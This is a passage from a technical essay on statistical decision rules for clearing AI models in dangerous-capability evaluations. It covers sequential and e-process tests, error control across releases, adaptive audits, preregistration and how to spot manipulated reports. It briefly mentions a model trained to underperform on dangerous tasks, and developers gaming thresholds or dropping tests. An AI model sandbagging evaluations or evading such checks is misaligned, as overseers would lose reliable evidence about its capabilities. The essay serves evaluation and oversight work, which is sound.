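In A1, each failure adds 0.085 to the score and each success subtracts 1.609. The score is the logarithm of the money in the betting example.

The designer chooses a false-clearance rate α and a false-alarm rate β, and the evaluator continues until the score reaches one of two boundaries:

- clear the model at L ≥ ln[(1 − β)/α];
- stop without clearing it at L ≤ ln[β/(1 − α)].

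With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or ±2.944. Thirty-four straight failures bring the score to 2.895 and the thirty-fifth brings it to 2.981, so the evaluator clears a model that fails its first 35 attempts. One success delays clearance to attempt 55, two to attempt 75 and three to attempt 95. The evaluator stops without clearing the model if its second success comes within 5 attempts, its third within 25 or its fourth within 45.

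Wald's approximation for the average length of the test divides the expected final score by the average change per attempt. For a harmless model, the expected final score is 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944 = 2.650 and the average change is 0.98 × 0.0852 − 0.02 × 1.609 = 0.0513, so the test takes about 52 attempts on average. The approximation ignores that the score usually lands slightly beyond a boundary. An exact calculation gives an average of about 54 attempts, a false-clearance rate of 4.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.0%.

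The shortest fixed test with both errors at or below 5% takes 89 attempts, so the average saving is 39%, close to the upper figure of 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report. About half of harmless models clear at attempt 35, but about 7% are still under test after attempt 95. Models between the two rates take the longest. A model at 5% takes nearly 80 attempts on average, and the test clears it only slightly more than half the time.

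*agent-risk* (2026), which uses a test of this kind to certify changes to AI agents, sets the boundaries at ln(1/α) and ln(1/β) instead. This strictly guarantees α, but A1 then needs one more failure before clearance. The proof of the cap on false certification assumes only that every episode has at least the threshold probability of harm, whatever happened before it. The formulas for power and average length assume independent episodes with a constant rate of harm.

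A capability evaluation can easily violate even the weaker assumption. If A1 has ten tasks and the evaluator makes ten attempts at each in turn, 35 straight failures cover only four tasks, so the evaluator would clear a model that can do the fifth task before testing it on that task. The evaluator should therefore draw a new task at random for each attempt, which also deals with most of the correlation between repeated attempts.

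### Looks at planned times

Checking the results after every attempt is sometimes impractical, for instance when human experts grade transcripts in batches. Group-sequential designs, which drug trials use widely, fix a small number of checks and set a stricter significance level for each so that the total error rate stays within α.

Two methods from the 1970s divide the allowed error among the looks. Stuart Pocock used the same level at every look, about 1.6% for five looks and a two-sided total of 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming made the early looks very strict and the last one close to an ordinary test. With five looks, their levels are roughly 0.0005%, 0.13%, 0.84%, 2.3% and 4.1%. A trial using Pocock's levels stops sooner when the evidence is strong, while one using O'Brien and Fleming's loses less power if it runs to the end.

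These levels rely on the normal approximation, so a designer of a short capability test should calculate the boundaries from the binomial distribution. Suppose the evaluator in A1 checks the results after 50 attempts and clears the model if it has at most 1 success. Otherwise, the evaluator continues to 100 attempts and clears the model if it has at most 4 successes. This rule clears a model at the threshold 4.8% of the time. It clears a harmless model 74% of the time at the first check and 95.7% of the time overall.

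Stopping early because the model is doing well needs no correction. If the model already has 5 successes at attempt 50, it can no longer be cleared, so the evaluator can skip the other 50 attempts without affecting the false-clearance rate.

The designer must fix the times of the looks and their boundaries in advance. A later version of the method instead fixes a spending function, which sets how much of α the evaluator may have used by each fraction of the planned attempts. The evaluator can then move or add looks, as long as the results so far don't influence that decision.

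### Evidence that survives any stopping rule

An e-process is an e-value that the evaluator updates as results arrive, with the property that its expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis at whatever point the evaluator decides to stop. The sceptic's running total in the betting example is one. Ville's inequality turns this property into an error rate:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

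Suppose the sceptic starts with $1 and stops betting once they have $20. If the null hypothesis is true, the average amount they end with can't exceed $1. If they reach $20 with probability P, that average is at least $20 × P, so P is at most 1/20.

This argument doesn't depend on how often the evaluator checks the results or on a maximum test length, so the evaluator can decide to extend the test after seeing a borderline result. Suppose C1 ends with 5 successes in 100 attempts. The sceptic holds about $1.04, and 35 further failures would bring the total past $20. If a second team runs those attempts next month, its results multiply the same total. The evaluator cannot start again from $1 after a bad run, because that would amount to rerunning the test until the model clears it.

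The table compares four ways of running A1. The e-process could continue indefinitely, but here it stops at 100 attempts to make the comparison fair.

| Design | Fixed in advance | False clearance at 10% | Clears a 2% model | Average attempts for a 2% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look at 100 | Length and cut-off | 2.4% | 94.9% | 100 |
| Looks at 50 and 100 | Times and cut-off at each | 4.8% | 95.7% | 63 |
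| Wald's test, no maximum | Two rates, two error levels | 4.9% | 97.0% | 54 |
| E-process to $20, at most 100 | α and the betting rule | 4.3% | 90.9% | 55 |

The e-process loses some power in a short test, but less than the same bet loses when it is checked only at the end. Checking the bet only at the end clears 85.9% of harmless models.

The sceptic can change the bet between attempts. Zhou and colleagues let the sceptic estimate the model's success rate from earlier attempts and bet accordingly, which helps if nobody knows how often harmless models succeed. The only firm condition is that the sceptic places each bet before seeing its result.

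The cost rule, which clears the model once the sceptic holds more than L × O0 dollars, also fits this framework. For C1 at 1:50 with a 20% prior, the threshold is $12.50, so by Ville's inequality the false-clearance rate is at most 8% however often the evaluator checks the results. At 1:1000, the threshold is $250 and the rate is at most 0.4%.

Patra and Jha report that Bayes factors, the Bayesian counterpart of the likelihood ratio, support conclusions that don't depend on when testing stopped only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. The betting example meets these conditions because it compares two fixed rates. Bayesian evaluators sometimes claim more broadly that their conclusions never depend on when they stopped, but a designer with a more complicated prior should check by simulation how often the stopping rule clears a model at the threshold.

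### Sequential tests of language models

Several recent papers apply these ideas to language models, mostly to estimate scores or rank models. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for counting the prompts with a success rate above a chosen level. The method keeps a probability distribution for the success rate on each prompt and next samples the prompt that should reduce the overall uncertainty most. It needed 43–44% fewer generations on average on two agent benchmarks, with 15 household tasks and 27 web-search questions, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversation.

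On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the method gained little because the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt. A dangerous-capability evaluation of a harmless model is similar, since the model fails almost every task. There are no informative prompts to return to, so the savings have to come from stopping early.

Other researchers use confidence sequences, intervals that contain the true value at every sample size at once with the stated probability. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build one by running a bet against every possible average score and keeping the scores whose bets have not yet reached 1/α. They use records of older models to choose informative questions for the new one, though choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes did better than the more elaborate rules. The interval narrows more slowly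 when predictions are bad or when sampling concentrates on a few questions.

*CELEUS* (2026) stops once such an interval reaches a target precision. This is the wrong stopping point for a clearance, because the evaluator needs only the upper end of the interval to fall below the threshold rate. In A1, thirty-six failures are enough for this, even though the rate remains quite uncertain.

The closest match to a battery is work on leaderboards. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models after each complete run of a benchmark and limits the chance of ever reporting a false advantage for any pair. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs in 9 of 20 cases. The paper's method settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, using 67%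 fewer runs than the best competing method.

They combine the comparisons with a version of Holm's procedure for e-values. It sets a single bar for clearing anything:

1/α + the sum, over all e-values below 1/α, of (1/α − e-value).

In the battery at 5%, two e-values are below 20, 5.7 for B1 and 1.0 for C1. Adding their shortfalls to 20 gives a threshold of 20 + 14.3 + 19.0 = 53.3. B2 and A1 easily exceed it. A2, at 31, does not, but seven more failed trials would raise it above the threshold, and the evaluator is free to run more trials. Ordinary Holm cleared four evaluations on the same results, but it does not allow the evaluator to add trials this way.

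Gao and colleagues also warn that different random seeds do not make runs independent if the runs share a cache, a provider's internal state or a source of randomness in the grader. Nobody can detect this dependence from the finished table of scores. Their fallback is to treat each complete run as one observation, which is safe but discards much of the evidence within each run.

### Audits that hunt for a weakness

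All these tests sample tasks from a pool that the designer fixed. A skilled red-teamer instead follows each hint of success towards the tasks where the model seems strongest and stops when satisfied, so the results don't measure average performance over the pool. Zhou and colleagues ask what such an audit can establish.

The paper defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the model's average score falls below a threshold q. For a dangerous capability, a failure mode is instead a group of tasks on which the model succeeds too often. The paper then sets up two opposing null hypotheses.

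The null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode, so rejecting it shows that the system has a weakness. Before each observation, the auditor picks a group and bets that the system is weak on it. If no group is weak, no way of picking groups makes money on average, so the bound on the false-positive rate holds however the auditor chooses.

The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m observations and stay on it. Rejecting this null means the system has passed the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject it before observation m with more power than the test's error rate, because until then an auditor who is about to succeed looks exactly like one who never will. The test therefore counts only the observations from m onwards. With a budget of 40 and the rates of A1, a pass would take at least 75 attempts.

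As with the clearing and flagging cut-offs in C1, the auditor can run both tests at the full α, because at most one of the two null hypotheses is true.

A pass shows only that this auditor would not have found a failure. It shows that the system has no failure mode only if the auditor is certain to find any existing one eventually, and even then only as the budget grows without limit. A weak auditor passes nearly every system. For example, an auditor who picks 40 inputs at random has a 13% chance of missing a failure mode that covers 5% of inputs.

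In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions to simulate models that were accurate in biology and physics but weak in chemistry. They set a threshold of 85% and allowed at most 250 observations. An automated auditor that used each answer to decide where to look next found the weakness far more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which frequently passed the weak models. An auditor told where the weakness was needed only about 15 to 25 observations. None of the methods reported a weakness when there was none.

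The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories and fell below the 83% threshold in 11 of them. The adaptive auditor had no access to the categories, but it ended up sampling the inaccurate ones most. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

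For dangerous capabilities, this makes adaptive auditing much better suited to flagging than to clearing, because a clearance depends on how good the auditor is and a flag does not. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work. One modest check is to give the auditor models with known, hidden capabilities and count how many of those capabilities it finds.

### One error limit for all releases

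A new version is a different model, so the old clearance does not cover it and the evaluator has to test again. At 5% per release the chance of at least one false clearance climbs with the number of dangerous releases. If someone has promised to keep the total below α for a whole line of models, without knowing how many there will be, the designer can divide α along an endless series. A common choice gives release number t the level

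α_t = 6α/(π² × t²).

The levels add up to α because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The next table applies this to one evaluation with α = 5% and 100 attempts per release.

| Release | Level | Most successes allowed | Chance of clearing a harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 4 | 94.9% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 2 | 67.7% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 2 | 67.7% |
| 4 | 0.19% | 1 | 40.3% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1 | 40.3% |
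| 10 | 0.03% | 0 | 13.3% |

By the fifth release, the evaluator fails to clear most harmless models. Longer tests fix this, and the extra length is manageable. At the fifth release's level of 0.12%, 188 attempts with a cut-off of 7 clear a harmless model about 96% of the time. The tenth release needs 223 attempts with a cut-off of 8. Over ten releases, the level falls a hundredfold while the test becomes a little more than twice as long.

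The series can still assign most of its error allowance to releases that could not be falsely cleared. If capabilities only rise, a false clearance is impossible until the model crosses the threshold. If that happens at the fourth release, the first three have already used 4.1 of the 5 percentage points, and the actual total chance of a false clearance is at most 0.9%. The level also depends on the number of releases, so a developer that ships ten small updates faces a stricter test than one that makes the same progress in a single release.

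Without a cap on the total, the cost rule gives a better reason for becoming stricter, based on evidence about the model rather than its version number. As models approach the threshold, the prior probability of the capability rises, so the best cut-off falls. For C1 at 1:50, raising the prior from 5% to 40% lowers the cut-off from 4 successes in 100 to 2.

If a developer tests several checkpoints from the same training run and releases one that cleared the evaluation, the model has had several chances to pass. The designer should either divide the allowed error among the checkpoints or retest the chosen one with fresh attempts.

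### Earning error budget from clearances

Online false-discovery control offers a way to avoid ever-shrinking levels. It treats the significance level as money. Every test costs something, and every rejection earns some back. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, applies one such method, LORD, to AI systems that generate and test scientific hypotheses in long streams. The level for test t is

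α_t = γ_t × W0 + (α − W0) × the sum, over all earlier rejections, of γ_(t − τ),

where W0 is the starting budget, τ is the time of an earlier rejection, and the weights γ decline with time and sum to 1. A recent rejection therefore raises the level more than an old one.

In Sargsyan's illustration, α is 5%, W0 is a tenth of that, and the first test's significance level is 0.027%. After that test succeeds, the second test's level is 0.247%. Its p-value of 0.048 would be significant at 5% but not at this level, and the third test's level drops to 0.057%. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the method kept the false discovery rate near 1% against a 5% target, while testing every hypothesis at 5% gave a rate of 41%.

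Suppose a developer uses this rule for clearances, with the same settings, and its first ten releases are harmless and all pass. Each clearance adds to the error budget, so the eleventh release is tested at a significance level of 0.52%, about 19 times the level for the first. If the eleventh is the first with the dangerous capability, it faces the most lenient test in the series. The guarantee permits this because one wrong clearance after ten correct ones means that only one clearance in eleven is wrong.

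The rule would loosen the test for a stronger model because weaker ones had passed, but ten clearances of weaker models are little evidence that a stronger one is safe. A developer could also loosen later tests by releasing trivial variants that are certain to pass. These problems remain even though 0.52% is still a strict level by most standards and a defender of the rule could choose a lower α. The guarantee also requires the p-value of each true null hypothesis to be independent of the other p-values, which may not hold when successive versions are tested on the same tasks.

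Reversing the null hypothesis does not fix the method. If the evaluator presumes the capability absent and each flag adds to the error budget, the significance level falls to about 0.002% after ten releases without a flag, and the evaluator will probably miss the first release that crosses the threshold. Online control, like DISCO, belongs in the search for behaviours worth testing.

### Reusing the same tasks

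Reusing the same tasks for every version saves money and allows precise comparisons between versions, but it can also repeat a clearance that was due to chance. Suppose three successive versions can each solve the same 10% of the tasks in the A1 pool and none of the others. A random draw of 100 tasks has a 2.4% chance of containing at most 4 solvable ones, few enough for a version to be cleared. If all three versions are tested on the same draw, there is also a 2.4% chance that all three are cleared. Drawing new tasks for each version raises the chance that at least one is cleared to 6.9%, but lowers the chance that all three are to about 1 in 75,000.

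The expected number of false clearances is the same either way, but in only one case can the next test correct an error in the last one. That correction is quite valuable when the developer can still apply the measure later.

Reusing tasks also lets their results influence the model's training. If a developer trains a version to do worse on dangerous tasks and checks its progress on the evaluation's own tasks, the version may fail those but still be able to do others from the pool. Correcting for the number of looks does not fix this. Sargsyan's system addresses a similar problem by reserving separate validation data for each hypothesis, and a sandbox can remove the data files entirely while model-written code runs. Removing the files still does not protect a public benchmark, because code can often reconstruct it from a standard software library.

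A designer can follow the same practice with a private reserve of tasks, using a new batch for each release and reusing a few old tasks only to compare versions. Stopping early makes the reserve last longer, since Wald's test uses an average of 54 tasks on a harmless model instead of 89.

### How long a crossed threshold goes unnoticed

Across a series of releases, an error is larger the longer it lasts. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, presents an early model of the delay in detecting dangers. The model places dangers on a single severity scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assumes that AI systems advance by one unit per time step. Tests detect dangers at some rate per unit of severity, and a system's estimated danger is the highest severity they have detected.

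A programme that tests equally well across the scale has an average delay of 0.5 steps after the crossing. A programme with a quarter of that detection rate has an average delay of 1.5 steps and misses the crossing just under 10% of the time. (Rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit reproduce these figures. The chance of no detection over five units at a rate of 0.5 is e^(−2.5), or 8%.) If testing is thin above severity 6, the weaker programme misses the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold is in the thinly tested region, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

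Bova and colleagues chose these numbers only for illustration. Their model also assumes no false alarms and puts all danger on one scale, whereas a real battery covers separate fields with no common scale. The useful result is that a programme needs sensitive tests beyond the threshold as well as up to it, because a system that crosses the threshold undetected will otherwise soon reach levels of danger for which nobody has built tests.

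In the invented battery, chance errors add little to the delay in detection. Suppose the developer evaluates C1 every six months and the capability crosses the threshold at a random time between two evaluations. On average, three months then pass before the next evaluation. A 2.4% chance of a false clearance at that evaluation adds about four days, and less if the capability has grown well past 10% by then. Halving the interval between evaluations saves far more time than any change to α. A persistent hidden fault, by contrast, can delay detection indefinitely.

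More frequent testing produces more false alarms. If a harmless model took monthly C1 tests, each with a 5.1% false-alarm rate, it would trigger at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the same trade-off in monitoring deployed systems, where the operator tracks a score over time and raises an alarm when a running statistic crosses a boundary. A lower boundary shortens the detection delay but produces more false alarms. Xie suggests that an alarm might trigger an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature, and that guarantees established before a change may need to be rebuilt afterwards. A developer could similarly use cheap monthly tests to decide when to bring forward the next full evaluation. A month without an alarm would not postpone any full evaluation, and the model would still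 need a full clearance at its next release.

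## Writing the plan down and checking a published report against it

Every error rate so far holds only if the evaluator set the rules before seeing any results. If the model succeeds 5 times on A1 and the developer then decides that 5 is low enough, the stated 2.4% no longer describes the test it ran. If the developer files a dated plan with someone outside the team before testing, others can check whether the rules changed. Researchers call this preregistration.

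### A completed plan

The table is a plan for the invented battery. It combines the choices from earlier sections and adds a judgement of how serious an error would be for each decision.

| Item | Biology (A1, A2) and cyber (B1, B2) | AI research (C1) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Skip the measure for a field only if both its tests clear the model | Skip extra weight security only if C1 clears the model |
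| Null hypothesis | The true success rate is at least 10% on at least one of the two task pools | The true success rate is at least 10% |
| Prior and cost ratio | 20% for each field; 1:20, because the developer can restore safeguards or limit access later | 20%; 1:50, because nobody can recall stolen weights |
| Limit on false clearance | 2.4% for each field | 0.2% |
| Attempts and cut-off | 100 per test, at most 4 successes | 200, at most 8 successes |
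| Chance of a false alarm | 9.9% for each field | 2.0% |
| Family and correction | The three decisions share 5% in fixed, unequal parts (weighted Bonferroni); no correction between two tests that must both clear | Same |
| Dependence | One attempt at each randomly drawn task; no assumption about how the tests are related | Same |
| Set-up | One set of tools and prompts, fixed after a pilot on other tasks; a reference model with the capability must succeed first | Same |
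| Stopping | One look at the end; stop early only when clearance has become impossible | Same |
| If not cleared | Apply the measure; report 5 to 15 successes on a test as "not ruled out" and 16 or more as "present" | Apply the measure; report 9 to 27 as "not ruled out" and 28 or more as "present" |
| Retest | Needs a new plan, and its error limits count on top of the 5% | Same |

C1 gets 200 attempts because its share of the 5% is small. With 100, it would raise a false alarm on a harmless model about a third of the time. If results are independent, a harmless model triggers none of the three measures about 80% of the time under this plan.

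People will probably dispute the cost ratios more than anything else in the table. A critic who thinks 1:20 is far too low for biology can object before the test, or use the published counts afterwards to see what a stricter ratio would have changed. With the same prior, a ratio of 1:200 lowers the best cut-off for a single test of 100 attempts from 4 successes to 2.

The plan also needs a rule for technical faults. If an evaluator checks only the successes for faults, some successes will be thrown out while failures with faults still count. The plan should list the faults that void an attempt, and someone who cannot see the score should apply the list.

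### Dating the plan and logging changes

A plan is most convincing if it is fixed before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models and then, on 25 March 2026, fixed a protocol for models that did not yet exist. The protocol also specified which future models would count, namely mid-tier conversational models from four named providers, excluding small or special-purpose variants. Six models qualified, and the researchers could not have tuned the protocol to them or picked the convenient ones afterwards. An AI developer can offer less assurance because it can experiment on checkpoints of its own next model, but it can still lodge the plan before testing the first checkpoint.

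Changing a plan is not a fault in itself. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered forecasts of how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in real use. The team replaced them six weeks later, after the model's release, because they had made their simulation more realistic. The new forecasts were dated 20 April, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The amendment did not change the hypotheses, scoring rule or statistical tests. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and fixed an error in one of the baselines, and they disclosed the fix, which made that baseline stronger.

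*Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how AI agents hand requirements to one another, has a longer log of amendments. The researchers applied Holm's procedure within small families of hypotheses, each fixed before the runs it governed, and made no correction across families. They froze two amendments before querying any model. Most of the others came before the runs or analyses they governed but after earlier results were known. The researchers acknowledge that the predictions in one of these were therefore not blind. The most consequential change replaced one family of models with another.

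The reader of a capability report also needs to know which results the developer had seen before each change. If the developer changed C1's cut-off before seeing any results, the error guarantee still holds. If it had already seen the results of A1 and B1, it may have been able to guess how C1 would turn out, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. If it changed the cut-off after seeing C1's result, the guarantee no longer holds.

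*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is worth the trouble even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, though it reports that some researchers doubt this. Its reason is that cheap runs make it easy to keep trying until something works, so the plan has to provide the restraint that cost used to provide. In the paper's template, researchers state how many prompts they tried in the pilot, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. This information would be hard to get from the final report, because the pilot runs don't appear there.

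### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, is the published standard closest to such a plan. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with feedback from 23 experts (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Several of its 28 criteria correspond to rows of the table. Under these criteria, developers should state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they set those ranges before the test. They should report the number of test items and runs, with a measure of uncertainty. They should also explain how the evidence led to the verdict, what results would have overturned it, and whether they had registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

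The criteria do not include a tolerated error rate, the weighing of harms behind it, the family of tests, a correction for multiple tests or a stopping rule. A developer could therefore satisfy all 28 without reporting how often its procedure would clear a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard grades the reporting and not the evaluation, so a badly flawed test can score full marks if the developer describes it fully.

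One of their model answers shows why the missing items matter. An invented developer raises a model's risk level only if at least three of five conditions hold, such as a novice uplift of 30 percentage points or a majority vote of an expert panel. The developer states this rule clearly and files it in advance, but readers can't work out how often it would miss a dangerous model unless the developer also publishes the conditions' detection rates. If each condition had a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous model, independently of the others, the rule would miss the model 32% of the time, whereas a rule that acted on any one condition would miss it 1% of the time.

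*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, describes a rule better suited to clearances. The rule treats a risk as present if the model meets any one of several sets of requirements, each of which is a separate path to the attack. To clear the model, an evaluator has to rule out every path. One missing capability rules out a path, so tests of different capabilities on the same path have to share its α. Irregular also fixes a success rate in advance (10% in its example) and defines the model's capability level as the task difficulty at which the model's success curve crosses that rate. The method gives no error range for the crossing point, which could move a good deal if the evaluator ran few attempts near it.

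Government guidance concentrates on measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026 and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the draft's practice on statistical analysis distinguishes variation due to sampling a model's answers from variation due to sampling test items, and treats the number of trials per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft also includes a practice on qualifying claims. These practices help an evaluator estimate a success rate, but a clearance also needs a rule for acting on the estimate.

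*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators. The network asks them to record every revision of a test protocol, with the reason and the effect on results, which would expose much of the hidden trial and error. It also recommends grading all models identically but allowing prompts to differ, since a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do. The guidance does not cover the decision rule, because it excludes the interpretation of results. It also leaves red-teaming, human uplift studies and agent evaluations to other documents, and agent evaluations would probably make up most of the battery's cyber and AI research tests.

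The Frontier Model Forum asks for analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty and threat simulations with enough statistical power to detect meaningful effects. It also recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. With a plan like the one above, that separation would keep the person who wants to ship the model from deciding whether a crashed attempt counts.

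### What model reports have disclosed

McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers' model reports, often called system cards, frequently omitted key numbers and basic details of their methods. Their examples concern older models, so they do not show how today's reports compare. For its o3 report, OpenAI used a laboratory-protocol benchmark that it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the score with other published results without knowing exactly what had changed. In OpenAI's o1 report, the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. A developer that had tested only the version without safeguards, expecting it to be more capable, would have underestimated the model.

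They also credit OpenAI and Anthropic for saying how long each expected a model just below a threshold to stay there, since this estimate gives others time to prepare.

### Signs of trouble in a report

If a report gives the number of attempts and successes, a reader can check whether they support clearing the model. For example, by the rule of three, a model that fails all 48 tasks in a test could still have a true success rate of about 6%. If the developer's threshold is 1%, the test has not cleared the model, even if the report's summary lists it as cleared.

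To check whether a developer moved a threshold after the results came in, a reader can compare the threshold with the developer's framework and its report on the previous model. The effect on the false-clearance rate depends on how far the developer would have been willing to move the threshold. If it would have accepted any result up to 7 successes on A1, the real cut-off was 7 and the real false-clearance rate was 20.6%, even if the model succeeded only 4 times.

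Dropping an evaluation can do far more harm. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold on A1 and harmless on A2. With both tests, the developer wrongly skips the safeguards at most 2.4% of the time. If the developer drops A1 after a bad result and relies on A2 alone, the rate rises to 95%. A developer may have a good reason to retire a test, such as leaked questions, but it should still name the test, report the result and explain what replaced it.

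Uncounted reruns are harder to spot. Clues may include a number of attempts that is round in most evaluations but not in one, or results from several checkpoints with only the last in the table. Repetition can also make a harmless model look dangerous. If an evaluator makes five attempts at each task and keeps the best, a harmless model with a 2% success rate per attempt appears to succeed 9.6% of the time. A1 would then clear it only about 3% of the time. Keeping the best attempt is a sensible way to imitate a persistent attacker, provided the designer sets the threshold rate for five attempts, not one.

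A developer may try several set-ups and publish one score, as with the five sets of tools in the earlier C1 example. The researchers preregistering for future models tried 11 set-ups in their pilot. With that many, a model at the threshold would pass about 23% of the time if results are independent. Under one STREAM criterion, developers should report results under other test conditions or say that they ran none. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model scores 47.3% with the standard set-up, 52.6% with better scaffolding, and 63.7% with more computing resources and the best of five answers. If the developer had ruled the capability out at any score below 60%, as in another example, the first two results would clear the model and the third would not.

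A finding of "no significant difference" is a questionable basis for a clearance. If 5 of 50 novices complete a task without the model and 10 of 50 complete it with the model, the difference is not significant by the usual test (p is about 0.16), yet the data are compatible with an uplift of up to about 22 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test against limits fixed beforehand. Only the upper limit matters for a clearance.

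Vaccaro and colleagues also want lenient corrections for multiple tests in uplift studies, because the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks, and they ask for raw and corrected p-values side by side. Lenient corrections suit studies where the null hypothesis is no uplift, but the battery's null hypothesis is that the danger is present, so a lenient correction there would make false clearances more likely.

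Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They propose independent auditors with access to confidential records and the freedom to set their own criteria, under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. An auditor could find dropped tests and uncounted reruns by comparing the plan with the complete log of runs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a secure register of plans and review the methods before data collection starts, so that developers would not have to publish dangerous details.

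### When experts make the final judgement

A critic may object that developers no longer decide this way. Capable models now score so high on many tests that the results cannot rule anything out, as with Astra's 100% on known software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments as combining test results with expert judgement and wider context. If a panel of experts makes the final decision, an error rate for A1 may seem irrelevant.

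But under the plan, a model that saturates the evaluation by scoring 100% has not been cleared, so the measure applies. If experts then conclude that the model is safe enough without the measure, they are overriding the default, and the developer should report the verdict as an override and give the experts' reasons. Without a plan, the same verdict can look like a routine reading of ambiguous evidence.

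The developer can also fix much of the panel's procedure in advance: who sits on it, what question they answer, what evidence they see, how many votes are needed to clear a model and what happens if they disagree. These rules affect the chance of error. Suppose nine experts vote and each has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading briefing, the majority may be wrong 30% of the time, and adding more experts won't help. STREAM covers part of this by asking developers to describe notable disagreements and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

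Nobody knows what the 70% figure would be for a real panel. A developer could start estimating it by recording each judgement with a date and a prediction that later evidence can test, much as the GPT-5.4 researchers did with their forecasts. The record would grow slowly, and even if a panel cleared twenty models and every clearance proved right, the 95% upper limit on the share of its clearances that are wrong would still be 14%. That assumes its judgements are comparable and any mistakes would be discovered.

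The objection holds for some decisions. If a developer applies a precautionary measure to every new model, no model is cleared to go without it, so there is no error rate to control. The objection also holds when the verdict is partly a forecast, as with Anthropic's finding on AI research, though the company can still publish what it expects, by when, and which observation would prove it wrong.
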